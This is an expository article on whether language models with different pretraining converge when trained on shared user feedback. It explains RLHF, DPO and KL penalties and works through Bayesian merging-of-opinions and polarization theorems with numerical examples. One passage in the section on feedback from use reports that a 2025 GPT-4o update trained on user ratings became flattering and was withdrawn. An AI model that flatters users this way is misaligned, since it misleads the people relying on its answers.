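# When Differently Pretrained Models Converge Under Shared Deployment Feedback

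## What counts as shared feedback and as convergence

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, given what comes before it. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict these tokens across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant, partly by using people's judgments about which answers are better. After release, users provide more judgments by rating or correcting answers, and developers can train on these too. Two companies that pretrained their models on different documents may therefore train them further on feedback from much the same public. This could make the models more alike, preserve their original differences, or widen them. Statisticians and economists asked a version of this question decades before language models existed, about people who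 hold different opinions and then see the same evidence.

### From base model to assistant

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fully post-trained assistant, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

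The first step in turning a pretrained model into an assistant is instruction tuning, in which developers continue next-token training on example questions with good answers. Preference training follows. In the classic recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers people would tend to prefer. It is a modified language model, usually the same instruction-tuned one. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

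A reward model only approximates people's judgment, and optimizing too hard against it produces answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which preference training started. They measure this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight of the penalty is the KL strength, τ. Increasing τ keeps the trained model closer to the reference policy and reduces the influence of the reward.

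Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. For each pair of chosen and rejected answers, it compares how much training has raised the probability of each answer relative to the reference policy. Every update widens the margin in favor of the chosen answer. As Lambert explains, DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with τ again setting the balance, but in its basic form it learns from stored pairs and generates no new answers during training.

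The penalty gives the starting model a lasting influence on the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this influence can be understood in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possibilities, and reweights it as evidence comes in. In preference training, the reference policy serves as the prior and the reward serves as the evidence. The ideal result is the reference policy's distribution, reweighted toward answers with high reward. Two models with different pretraining are then like two learners who start with different priors and see the same evidence.

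The comparison describes the target of training, which training does not always reach. Fan (2026) notes in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that many of the algorithms in use optimize approximations of the exact objective. Korbak and colleagues also conceded that their account does not explain some regularities, such as why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

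Still, starting models do behave somewhat like priors. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand instruction examples, including a few dozen metaphors. When asked for a metaphor about time, the resulting model already favored "time is a river", which appeared nowhere in those examples. Adding one example was enough to strengthen a favored image like this, but the researchers had to repeat a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich five to seven times before the model adopted it. This was instruction tuning, so it bears on preference training only by analogy, but it shows that an unfamiliar answer can need much more evidence than a familiar one.

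### Feedback from use

Deployment feedback takes several forms, of which ratings are the most familiar. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. It withdrew the update because the model had become flattering, and later judged that the added signal may have contributed. Anthropic tells users of its Claude models that it may train on the conversations they rate. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, six leading US companies feed user inputs back into their models.

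Users also give feedback without meaning to. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats a user's corrections to a draft as a penalty for the model that wrote it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses follow-up messages, such as a complaint that the user had asked for only yes or no. Its training signal is how much the probability of the model's earlier answer changes when the model is shown the complaint.

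A deployed model can be retrained on its users' responses within hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

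### Four things that "shared feedback" can mean

"Shared feedback" can mean several things, which differ in what they hold constant. In the strictest sense, developers train both models on the same stored file of prompts, answers and choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 IT 2B, both instruction-tuned rather than base models, with identical data and settings. The reward models' scores still differed depending on the starting model. So two companies that buy the same comparisons and each fit their own reward model may end up optimizing different rewards.

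Under a shared judge, the same raters or the same reward function assess both models, each on its own answers. Online RLHF works this way, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a cycle. The current model writes two answers to a new prompt, a judge picks one, the pair joins a growing dataset, and the developers retrain the model on everything collected so far. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) contrasts this with the offline case, where the dataset is fixed in advance and the model in training has no effect on it.

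An invented example shows why the difference matters. A user who is nervous about a presentation asks two models for help. One rater judges both models' replies and always prefers a sympathetic paragraph to a list of tips, and a list to a joke. Model 1 writes jokes and lists in equal numbers, and model 2 does the same with lists and paragraphs. If each model produces 1,000 pairs of replies, about 500 of its pairs will contain one reply of each kind. The list wins all of these comparisons in model 1's data and loses all of them in model 2's, so the same rater pushes model 1 toward lists and model 2 away from them. The preference for sympathetic paragraphs enters model 1's data only if model 1 sometimes writes one.

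With a shared population, each model has its own users, but both groups are random samples of the same public. Given enough users, chance differences between the groups average out, although each group still sees only its own model's answers. In practice the samples may not be random, because people choose their assistants. Where political identity influences that choice, each model receives own-audience feedback, which comes only from the kind of person who picked it.

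In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations using synthetic feedback built from survey responses. They trained two copies of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, one on the preferences of a mostly Democratic audience and the other on those of a mostly Republican one. The copies then chose different answers to 31.9% of survey questions that were not in the training data. When both copies were trained on pooled feedback from the whole survey population, the figure was 3.8%. The contrast is large, but the exact percentages are uncertain because each condition ran only once.

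Finally, models can share text by training on one another's outputs or on those of a common third model. Lambert reports that the separate developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently chose to train on preference pairs in which the preferred answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. No users were involved, but any resulting similarity between the two models could easily be mistaken for the effect of shared user feedback.

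### Three outcomes, and the distance between two models

Two models converge if the distance between them shrinks as feedback accumulates, remain apart if it holds steady, and polarize if it grows. Movement in the same direction is not enough for convergence, since two models can both become more polite and still differ as much as before. The distance can also shrink for a while and then settle above zero, so finding that two models have become more alike does not show that they have become the same.

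Whether models have converged also depends on what is compared. Models may come to agree on the questions used in training and still differ on new ones. Törnberg and colleagues therefore tested models on unseen questions and, in a stricter trial, on whole political topics that they had removed from the training data. Researchers can also compare the values behind the answers. Christian and colleagues, for example, compared how highly reward models ranked words for individual achievement, such as "success", and words for relationships, such as "love". Models that agree in their answers can still differ internally. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for models that perform alike on some measure but differ in their internal representations or in individual answers. Parameters are a poor basis for comparison because those of different-sized networks don't correspond one to one. Below,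 "convergence" refers to answers unless the text specifies otherwise.

For answers, the natural measure is the output gap, the total variation distance between the two models' answer distributions. If the models give answer $y$ the probabilities $p(y)$ and $q(y)$, the gap is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|.$$

The output gap runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for models that never give the same answer. With only two possible answers, it is the difference between the two models' probabilities of giving one of them. If one model picks answer A 80% of the time and another picks it 20% of the time, their output gap is 0.6.

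Odds express the same probabilities as a ratio, the probability of A divided by the probability of B. The first model's odds on A are 4 to 1 and the second's are 1 to 4, so the first model's odds are 16 times the second's. Suppose feedback in favor of A multiplies both models' odds by 16. The first model moves to 64 to 1, or 98.5%, and the second to 4 to 1, or 80%. The output gap falls from 0.6 to about 0.18, but the models have not converged in odds, because the first model's odds are still 16 times the second's.

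A third measure, common in experiments, counts the questions on which two models choose different answers. If each model gives its more probable answer, the two models in the example disagree before the feedback and agree completely after it. The same change can therefore count as full convergence, partial convergence or none, depending on the measure.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem in this area in 1962. It guarantees that two Bayesian learners' predictions merge if they see the same endless stream of evidence and one learner's prior gives positive probability to every event that the other's does. The theorem identifies the conditions that matter, but whether a language model meets them with finite feedback on its own answers is a separate factual question.

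Training experiments can address part of that question because researchers can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. This allowed Christian and colleagues to attribute differences between their reward models to the starting models. But these experiments differ from practice. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves had two or three billion parameters, far fewer than the largest assistants. In their main experiments, Törnberg and colleagues gave each model an audience with a 90-to-10 partisan split, which they present as a stress test, not an estimate of how users sort themselves today. They also trained no pairs of models on the same mix of feedback, so some of the disagreement they counted may come from chance variation between training runs.

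Observing deployed systems is realistic, but many causes act on those systems at once. Fortier and colleagues followed the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models through post-training, sampling 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts at every stage. After instruction tuning, before any preference training, a model's answers to the same prompt already read like paraphrases of one another, with an average similarity score above 0.7 (out of 1) on most prompts. DPO and the later reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The scores compare repeated answers from one model, but similarity between different companies' models could also predate user feedback, and a survey of finished products cannot separate that earlier similarity from the effect of the feedback. To separate them, researchers need measurements from before and after the feedback, and preferably a comparison model that never received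 it.

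## When Bayesian learners with different priors come to agree

*Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2018) traces the idea that shared evidence draws opinions together at least to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 considered two forecasters predicting a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes. Blackwell and Dubins gave the first general result in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Their result covers almost any kind of observation, and the observations need not be independent or come from an unchanging source.

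### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Two learners watch the same endless stream of observations, $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and so on. One starts with the prior $P$ and the other with the prior $Q$, both of them probability distributions over entire streams. After each observation, both learners condition on it: they discard every stream that does not fit and keep the rest in their original proportions. After $n$ observations, the distance between their opinions is

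$$d_n=\sup_A\,\bigl|P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)-Q(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\bigr|,$$

the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event $A$. This is the total variation distance, as in the output gap, but taken over the whole future instead of a single answer.

Both priors must be countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. $Q$ must also be absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, meaning that every event with probability zero under $P$ has probability zero under $Q$. Then $d_n$ goes to zero with probability one under $Q$, so the learner with prior $Q$ is certain that the two opinions will merge. If absolute continuity also holds in the other direction, both learners are certain of it.

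The theorem requires learners to share a single stream of data, which excludes many of the situations in which models share feedback. A stored file of comparisons meets this requirement, but online RLHF does not, because each model gets feedback on its own answers. The theorem also does not cover people who start from the same prior but hold different information, which is the subject of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Only the learners' predictions merge, so two models could come to predict users' choices identically and still write different answers.

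Countable additivity is a standard assumption, but Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice allow priors without it. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) showed in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that two such priors can satisfy absolute continuity and never merge. Without countable additivity, two priors may agree about every finite history and differ about infinite ones. Any data then support both equally, so a learner who divides its belief between them merges with neither.

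### Why the theorem holds

The proof follows a single number, the likelihood ratio

$$Z_n=\frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}.$$

If $Z_n$ is 3, then $Q$ gave the observed history three times the probability that $P$ gave it. Suppose the next observation is a coin flip, with probability $p$ of heads under $P$ and $q$ under $Q$. Heads multiplies the ratio by $q/p$, and tails multiplies it by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Averaged with $P$'s probabilities, the multiplier is

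$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p}=1.$$

Under $P$, then, the expected next value of the ratio is its present value. This makes the ratio a martingale, and Joseph Doob proved that a nonnegative martingale converges to a finite limit with probability one. Absolute continuity ensures that the limit $Z_\infty$ is the ratio of the two priors over whole streams, and that it is positive with probability one under $Q$.

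A ratio that has nearly settled is one that future observations will hardly change. But the ratio changes whenever something happens to which the learners gave different probabilities. Once it has settled, they must nearly agree about what is coming. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open teaching project in economics, puts this in a formula:

$$d_n=\frac{E_P\bigl[\,|Z_\infty-Z_n|\;\big|\;x_1,\dots,x_n\bigr]}{2Z_n}.$$

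The numerator is how much the learner with prior $P$ still expects the ratio to move, and it goes to zero. The denominator approaches a positive number.

### How long agreement takes

A coin of unknown bias shows how slow this can be. Statisticians often describe opinions about such a coin by a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like earlier flips. A learner with the prior Beta(8,2) predicts as if it had already seen eight heads and two tails, and a learner with Beta(2,8) as if it had seen the reverse. After $n$ shared flips with $k$ heads, their probabilities of heads on the next flip are

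$$\frac{8+k}{10+n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2+k}{10+n}.$$

If two learners start with the priors Beta(8,2) and Beta(2,8) and see the same $n$ coin flips, their posterior means differ by $6/(10+n)$. The gap doesn't depend on how many flips are heads, because that number cancels in the subtraction. If both priors are a hundred times as strong, Beta(800,200) and Beta(200,800), the gap is $600/(1000+n)$.

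| Shared flips | Gap, Beta(8,2) and Beta(2,8) | Gap, Beta(800,200) and Beta(200,800) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.594 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.545 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Both pairs of priors meet the theorem's conditions, because absolute continuity depends only on which events have probability zero, and strengthening the priors doesn't change that. The theorem therefore guarantees eventual agreement in both cases, but it doesn't limit how long agreement takes. If pretraining acts like a strong prior on some question, a realistic amount of feedback could leave most of the difference between two models in place without contradicting Blackwell and Dubins.

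Learners take longer to agree about the whole future than about the next flip. QuantEcon simulated two learners, with priors Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1), observing a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their predictions for the next flip differed by about 0.01, but $d_n$ was still 0.23. The gap for the next flip shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while $d_n$ in this example shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving $d_n$ takes about four times as many flips.

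How long the learners take to agree also depends on the coin's bias. In another simulation, QuantEcon drew 80 coins from the Beta(1,8) prior, which favors tails. After 2,000 flips, the average $d_n$ was still about 0.3. The learners were slowest to agree on coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the Beta(8,1) prior gave such coins almost no probability.

The distance also need not fall at every step. QuantEcon constructs a case with five possible outcomes and two observations, in which $d_n$ starts at 0.2. The learner with prior $P$ expects it to be 0.3 after the first observation, and the second observation brings it to zero. The distance can therefore grow temporarily even when the learners' beliefs eventually merge, and a researcher running a short experiment could mistake that growth for lasting polarization.

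### What absolute continuity requires

Suppose one learner is certain that a coin's probability of heads is 0.5 and another is certain that it is 0.6. Both give every finite string of heads and tails a positive probability, so neither ever sees anything it had considered impossible. Yet their predictions for the next flip will always differ by 0.1, because evidence can't change a prior that puts all its probability on one value.

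Their priors fail the condition because they disagree about whether the share of heads approaches 0.6 in the long run, which no finite record can establish. One learner gives this event probability one and the other gives it probability zero, so $d_n$ always equals 1. The priors are locally absolutely continuous, which concerns only finite histories, but the theorem needs global absolute continuity, which they lack.

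A language model that gives every token a nonzero probability also gives every finite text a nonzero probability. Any two such models with the same vocabulary therefore meet the local condition, but we can't infer from this whether they would merge.

Whether learners merge depends on how quickly their predictions approach each other. A theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 makes this precise for learners whose predictions do not depend on earlier observations. In QuantEcon's example, one learner expects a series of noisy measurements to center on zero, and another expects the $m$-th measurement to center on some value $\mu_m$. The learners merge if the squares of $\mu_m$ have a finite sum, as they do when $\mu_m$ shrinks like $1/m$. When $\mu_m$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, the sum is infinite and $d_n$ stays at 1, even though the learners' predictions for the next measurement grow ever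 closer. Language models do use earlier text, so this test does not carry over to them directly, but it shows how much stronger the global condition is than a requirement of positive probabilities.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that absolute continuity is necessary as well as sufficient for merging in the Blackwell–Dubins sense, as Stewart and Nielsen note in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*.

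Kalai and Lehrer had also used the theorem to argue that players who meet repeatedly in a game will eventually play roughly as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. That made the condition important to economists. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe it as agreement on which events are possible. They proved the theorem in a new way and interpreted lasting disagreement in terms of bets that both sides consider favorable, which run out when learners' opinions merge. Suppose the stubborn coin-watcher who believes the chance of heads is 0.5 sells the other, who believes it is 0.6, a ticket before every flip that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. At a price of 0.55, each expects to gain 0.05 per flip and is certain that their total winnings will grow without limit.

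### Strong and weak merging

The distance $d_n$ includes disagreement about events that nobody could finish observing, such as the exact long-run share of heads. Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, therefore distinguished strong merging, the Blackwell–Dubins sense in which $d_n$ goes to zero, from weak merging. Weak merging requires only that forecasts of the next $k$ observations, for any fixed $k$, get arbitrarily close to each other.

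Suppose a coin is fair, and one learner knows this while another starts from a Beta(8,2) prior on the probability of heads. As the flips accumulate, the second learner's estimate approaches 0.5, and the two merge weakly, meaning that they nearly agree about the next flip, the next ten or the next thousand. They never merge strongly, because they continue to disagree about the long-run share of heads. The first learner is certain that it will be exactly 0.5, but the second gives that exact value probability zero after any number of flips, because a Beta distribution is continuous.

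People use a model for one conversation at a time, so weak merging is the more relevant sense for comparing models in use. However, in a follow-up paper, *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging*, Miller and Sanchirico argued that pairs of priors typically fail to merge even weakly. They wrote of "the inherent vacuity of Bayesian updating on infinite product spaces", meaning that updating implies little without restrictions on the initial beliefs. They wanted those restrictions to come from knowledge of how people behave, and doubted that absolute continuity could serve as one.

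For language models, the corresponding restrictions would have to come from how developers build them. Heavily overlapping pretraining sets might bring two models' predictions close enough to merge under shared evidence. But then the overlap would explain much of the agreement, and one could not infer that models with less in common would also agree.

### When the evidence is uncertain

Conditioning assumes that learners become certain of what they have observed. Someone who glimpses a coin in dim light may end up only 80% sure that it shows heads. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The learner works out what it would believe if it were certain of heads and what it would believe if certain of tails, then averages the two, here with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

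Take the learners with priors Beta(8,2) and Beta(2,8), and suppose that the glimpse leaves both of them 80% sure of heads. Their probabilities of heads on the next flip become

$$0.8\cdot\tfrac{9}{11}+0.2\cdot\tfrac{8}{11}=0.80\quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\cdot\tfrac{3}{11}+0.2\cdot\tfrac{2}{11}\approx0.25.$$

The gap is 6/11, or about 0.55, the same as after a flip seen in full daylight. Suppose instead that the glimpse multiplies each learner's own odds on heads by four. The Beta(8,2) learner's odds go from 4:1 to 16:1, and the Beta(2,8) learner's from 1:4 to 1:1. The learners disagree about what the same glimpse showed, so the gap narrows only to about 0.59.

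One such step removes the general guarantee of eventual agreement, though agreement remains possible. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extended the Blackwell–Dubins result to "hard" shifts, where the evidence is uncertain but solid, as when both learners end up 80% sure. He also showed that merging does not hold in general for "soft" shifts, where the evidence is more fluid and its effect can depend on what a learner already believed, so we should expect rational learners to keep disagreeing in many situations.

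Even the positive result has demanding conditions, which Stewart and Nielsen set out. At every stage, the learners must give the same probabilities to the possible observations. Each learner must expect its later probabilities for these observations to equal, on average, its present ones. Absolute continuity must also hold uniformly, meaning that an event with a small enough prior probability must keep a small probability at every later stage. This limits how far the evidence can move any learner. Under these conditions, Stewart and Nielsen extended the result from two learners to many. If finitely many priors assign probability zero to the same events, those priors and all their weighted averages merge together, so a single bound eventually covers the disagreement between every pair.

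User feedback is often uncertain in this way. A thumbs-down may mean that an answer was false, too long or impolite. If two learners interpret the same click differently because they started with different expectations, they don't have the shared evidence that the theorem requires. Doubts about whether the source is reliable can also prevent agreement.

### Certainty by whose lights?

The "probability one" in the theorem is computed from a learner's own prior, so a learner can be certain that beliefs will merge and still be wrong. In another of QuantEcon's examples, one learner's prior for a coin's probability of heads is uniform between 0 and 0.5, while another's is uniform between 0 and 1. The narrow prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the broad one, so the narrow learner is certain that they will merge. If the coin in fact favors heads, the broad learner finds this out but the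 narrow one never can, and the distance between them rises from 0.5 to 1. The broad learner had given this polarization a probability of one half from the start.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, warns that an exception with "measure zero under the agent's prior" is less harmless than it sounds. A learner that is certain an unknown quantity equals zero will never learn that it is anything else. Theorems about learning still hold trivially for this learner, because its prior gives every other value probability zero. Stewart and Nielsen list the philosophers John Earman, Kevin Kelly and Gordon Belot among those less enthusiastic about such convergence results.

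Defenders can answer that others can share the learners' certainty. If two priors give probability zero to the same events, both learners are certain that their opinions will merge, and so is any onlooker who also gives those events probability zero. A critic who expects them to disagree forever must therefore give positive probability to some event that both learners rule out. The critic would have to justify this, which is possible because both learners can be wrong to rule out the same event.

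$Q$ can also stand for the process that actually produces the data, as Pomatto and colleagues describe. The probability in the theorem is then the real one, and merging means that the other learner's predictions become accurate. The condition is much harder to meet under this interpretation. No Beta prior meets it for a coin with a fixed bias, because such a prior gives the exact bias probability zero. A learner who considers only finitely many biases meets it if the true bias is among them.

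In some cases the objection does not matter because the gap can be calculated directly. The gap of $6/(10+n)$, for example, holds for every sequence of flips, including sequences that both learners consider impossible.

Vovk avoids the objection more generally by dropping priors over infinite streams altogether. Two forecasters announce probabilities before each observation. Each forecaster faces a different sceptic, who starts with one unit of money and bets at that forecaster's odds without ever risking debt. A sceptic who grows very rich has discredited the forecaster. Vovk proved that the two sceptics can coordinate their bets so that, whatever the observations, the product of their fortunes depends only on how far apart the forecasts have been.

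For forecasters who insist on 0.5 and 0.6, this product grows by about 1% per flip. After 1,000 flips it is about 25,700, so at least one sceptic has turned one unit into 160 or more. Forecasters who keep disagreeing by this much cannot both pass the test. This conclusion holds for every finite sequence, without relying on anyone's certainty. But it covers only forecasts of the next observation, and it does not imply that a discredited forecaster will change its predictions.

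## How the same evidence can leave learners apart or drive them further apart

The merging theorems concern forecasts of what learners will observe. When the observations are ratings, two learners can come to agree completely about future ratings and still disagree about whether the rated answer is true. The same ratings can even make one learner more confident that the answer is true and the other less confident.

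### When approval has two explanations

In a hypothetical example, learners A and B watch users rate a single answer. Reliable raters approve of a correct answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. For unreliable raters, these rates are reversed. A starts with a probability of 0.6 that the answer is correct and 0.9 that the raters are reliable. B starts with 0.4 and 0.3. Both initially treat correctness and reliability as independent. The approval rate then stays at 80% indefinitely.

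Two explanations fit this rate. Either the answer is correct and the raters are reliable, or the answer is wrong and the raters reward error. A's prior probabilities for these explanations are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so A's probability that the answer is correct rises to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. B's prior probabilities are 0.12 and 0.42, so B's probability that the answer is correct falls to 0.12/0.54, or about 0.22.

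| Probability that | A, before and after | B, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the next user approves | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.52 → 0.80 | 0.02 → 0 |
| the answer is correct | 0.60 → 0.93 | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.20 → 0.71 |
| the raters are reliable | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.30 → 0.22 | 0.60 → 0.71 |

After ten ratings, eight of them approvals, both learners are within 0.001 of their final views on correctness. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still holds, because here it applies only to their opinions about all future ratings, and the distance between those opinions starts at 0.04 and goes to zero.

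Danenberg (2025) points out in *Bayesian Polarization* that polarization can last only if some false state of the world would produce exactly the same signals as the true one. Otherwise, learners who rule nothing out converge on the truth. Danenberg also shows that, with two yes-or-no questions, essentially only one kind of public signal can permanently polarize learners on both. It reveals that the answers are linked but not which pair of answers is right. The ratings are such a signal, with correctness and reliability as the two questions.

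The second unknown is essential. If A and B agreed on how likely correct and wrong answers were to be approved, each rating would multiply both learners' odds by the same number. They would always move in the same direction, though the gap in probability could still widen for a while. Danenberg credits the economists Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff with the general proof, which covers any single quantity with finitely many possible values. Loh and Phelan (2017) describe a related problem. When data have fewer dimensions than the process generating them, two learners may disagree forever, and more strongly as they see more data.

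The example depends on the coincidence that both explanations predict 80% approval. If unreliable raters approved of wrong answers 70% of the time instead, the two explanations would predict different ratings, and after 240 approvals in 300 ratings, B would be more than 99% sure that the answer was correct. But B would need to know both percentages in advance.

### When learners are unsure what a signal means

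Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied learners who lack that knowledge. In the standard model of learning, everyone knows how often each signal occurs in each state of the world, so the long-run frequency reveals the state. The three economists instead gave each learner a spread of probability over all possible frequencies. In terms of ratings, a learner has one density, $f_{\text{correct}}$, for the approval rate of a correct answer, and another, $f_{\text{wrong}}$, for that of a wrong one. If the learner's prior probability that the answer is correct is $\pi$ and the long-run approval rate turns out to be $\rho$, its final odds on "correct" are

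$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{f_{\text{correct}}(\rho)}{f_{\text{wrong}}(\rho)}.$$

Both densities are always positive and finite, so no approval rate makes the learner certain. Two learners' forecasts of future ratings still merge, but their final odds differ except by coincidence.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this leftover disagreement can be substantial even when the uncertainty is tiny. Uncertainty of the right shape can have this effect however close the learners are to the standard model.

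Their proof uses a construction like this. One learner is 99.9% sure that users approve of correct answers, and disapprove of wrong ones, at a rate within 0.25 percentage points of 75%. Another is equally sure that the rate is within 0.25 points of 76%. Both reserve the remaining 0.1% for the possibility that ratings carry no information. The 75% learner starts with a probability of 1/3 that the answer is correct, and the 76% learner with 2/3. If the approval rate settles at 75%, the 75% learner becomes almost certain that the answer is correct. The 76% learner did not expect this rate, so it concludes that the ratings are uninformative and stays at 2/3. If the rate settles at 76%, the 76% learner becomes almost certain and the 75% learner stays at 1/3. At most other rates, neither learns anything about the answer. Whatever the rate, they end up at least about 1/3 apart. Before seeing any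 ratings, each was almost certain that it would learn the truth and that the other would not.

Giving up on a signal because of a one-point surprise seems extreme, but doubting a signal that is too strong can be sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a program, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that something was wrong with the measurements. Similarly, an approval rate of 100% might mean that users click the button out of habit.

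The harm from a little uncertainty often depends on the tails of the densities, meaning how fast they fall far from the expected value. Suppose a learner expects correct answers to get about 60% approval and wrong ones about 40%, and is undecided about whether a particular answer is correct. The answer gets 90% approval, which is 30 points above what the learner expects for a correct answer and 50 points above what it expects for a wrong one. If the learner's uncertainty about each rate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 90% rate is about 3,000 times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. Halving the standard deviation raises this ratio to about 80 trillion. In both cases, the surprising rate convinces the learner that the answer is correct.

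The result changes if the density falls only as a power of the distance. If the density is proportional to one over the distance squared, the smaller miss is $(50/30)^2\approx2.8$ times as likely as the larger, however much the learner's uncertainty shrinks, and the learner ends with a probability of about 0.74. Another undecided learner, who expected 90% approval for correct answers and 10% for wrong ones, ends close to 1. The two learners began in full agreement about the answer and are about 0.26 apart after seeing the ratings.

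A density $f$ has rapidly varying tails if, for every $x$ above 1, $f(mx)/f(m)$ goes to zero as $m$ grows. It has regularly varying tails if the ratio approaches a positive number. The normal and exponential distributions are rapidly varying, and the Pareto and Student's $t$ distributions are regularly varying. The log-normal is rapidly varying by this definition, although the paper's introduction groups it with the Pareto. Rapidly varying tails preserve agreement when each learner's uncertainty shrinks smoothly around its expected rate. The 75% and 76% learners don't meet this condition because their bands are sharp.

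A developer who doubts its own model of the raters could easily have beliefs with heavy tails. Someone who believes in a normal distribution but is unsure of its variance can end up with a $t$ distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that when the uncertainty is small enough, learners who would agree under the standard model come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. A training experiment that ended during this period would show convergence. The later separation might not matter in practice, since no deployed model receives infinitely many ratings, but the theorem gives no general figure for how long the period lasts.

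### One question or all of them

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, criticize what they call the "optimistic thesis about learning", that rational agents who learn the same evidence resolve their disagreements. They begin with finite evidence. In their main example, two polling experts consider an election with four candidates, 1 and 2 from one party and 3 and 4 from another. The experts then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries.

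| Probability of winning | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | First party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1, before | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Expert 2, before | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| Expert 1, after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Expert 2, after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Expert 1 thinks the first party has nominated its weaker candidate, and expert 2 thinks it has nominated its stronger one. Both reason correctly, and the news moves them apart on which party will win. Nielsen and Stewart call this polarization with respect to an event, or local polarization, meaning that the lower probability falls and the higher one rises. If the learners start with different probabilities, this happens exactly when the one with the higher probability considers the evidence more likely if the event is true than if it is false, and the other considers it less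 likely. In the rating example, A considers a long-run approval rate of 80% nine times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one, whereas B considers it less than half as likely for a correct answer.

Global polarization is an increase in the total variation distance between the learners' whole distributions. Either kind of polarization can occur without the other. In the election example, this distance is 1/3 both before and after the news. In a variant, it falls from 5/8 to 1/3 while the experts still move apart on which party will win. In a third example, the distance rises from 1/15 to 1/10, but there is no event on which the learners move in opposite directions. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes models with many linked beliefs in which, as in the variant, shared evidence brings the learners' joint distributions closer together but can still drive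 their views on particular propositions further apart.

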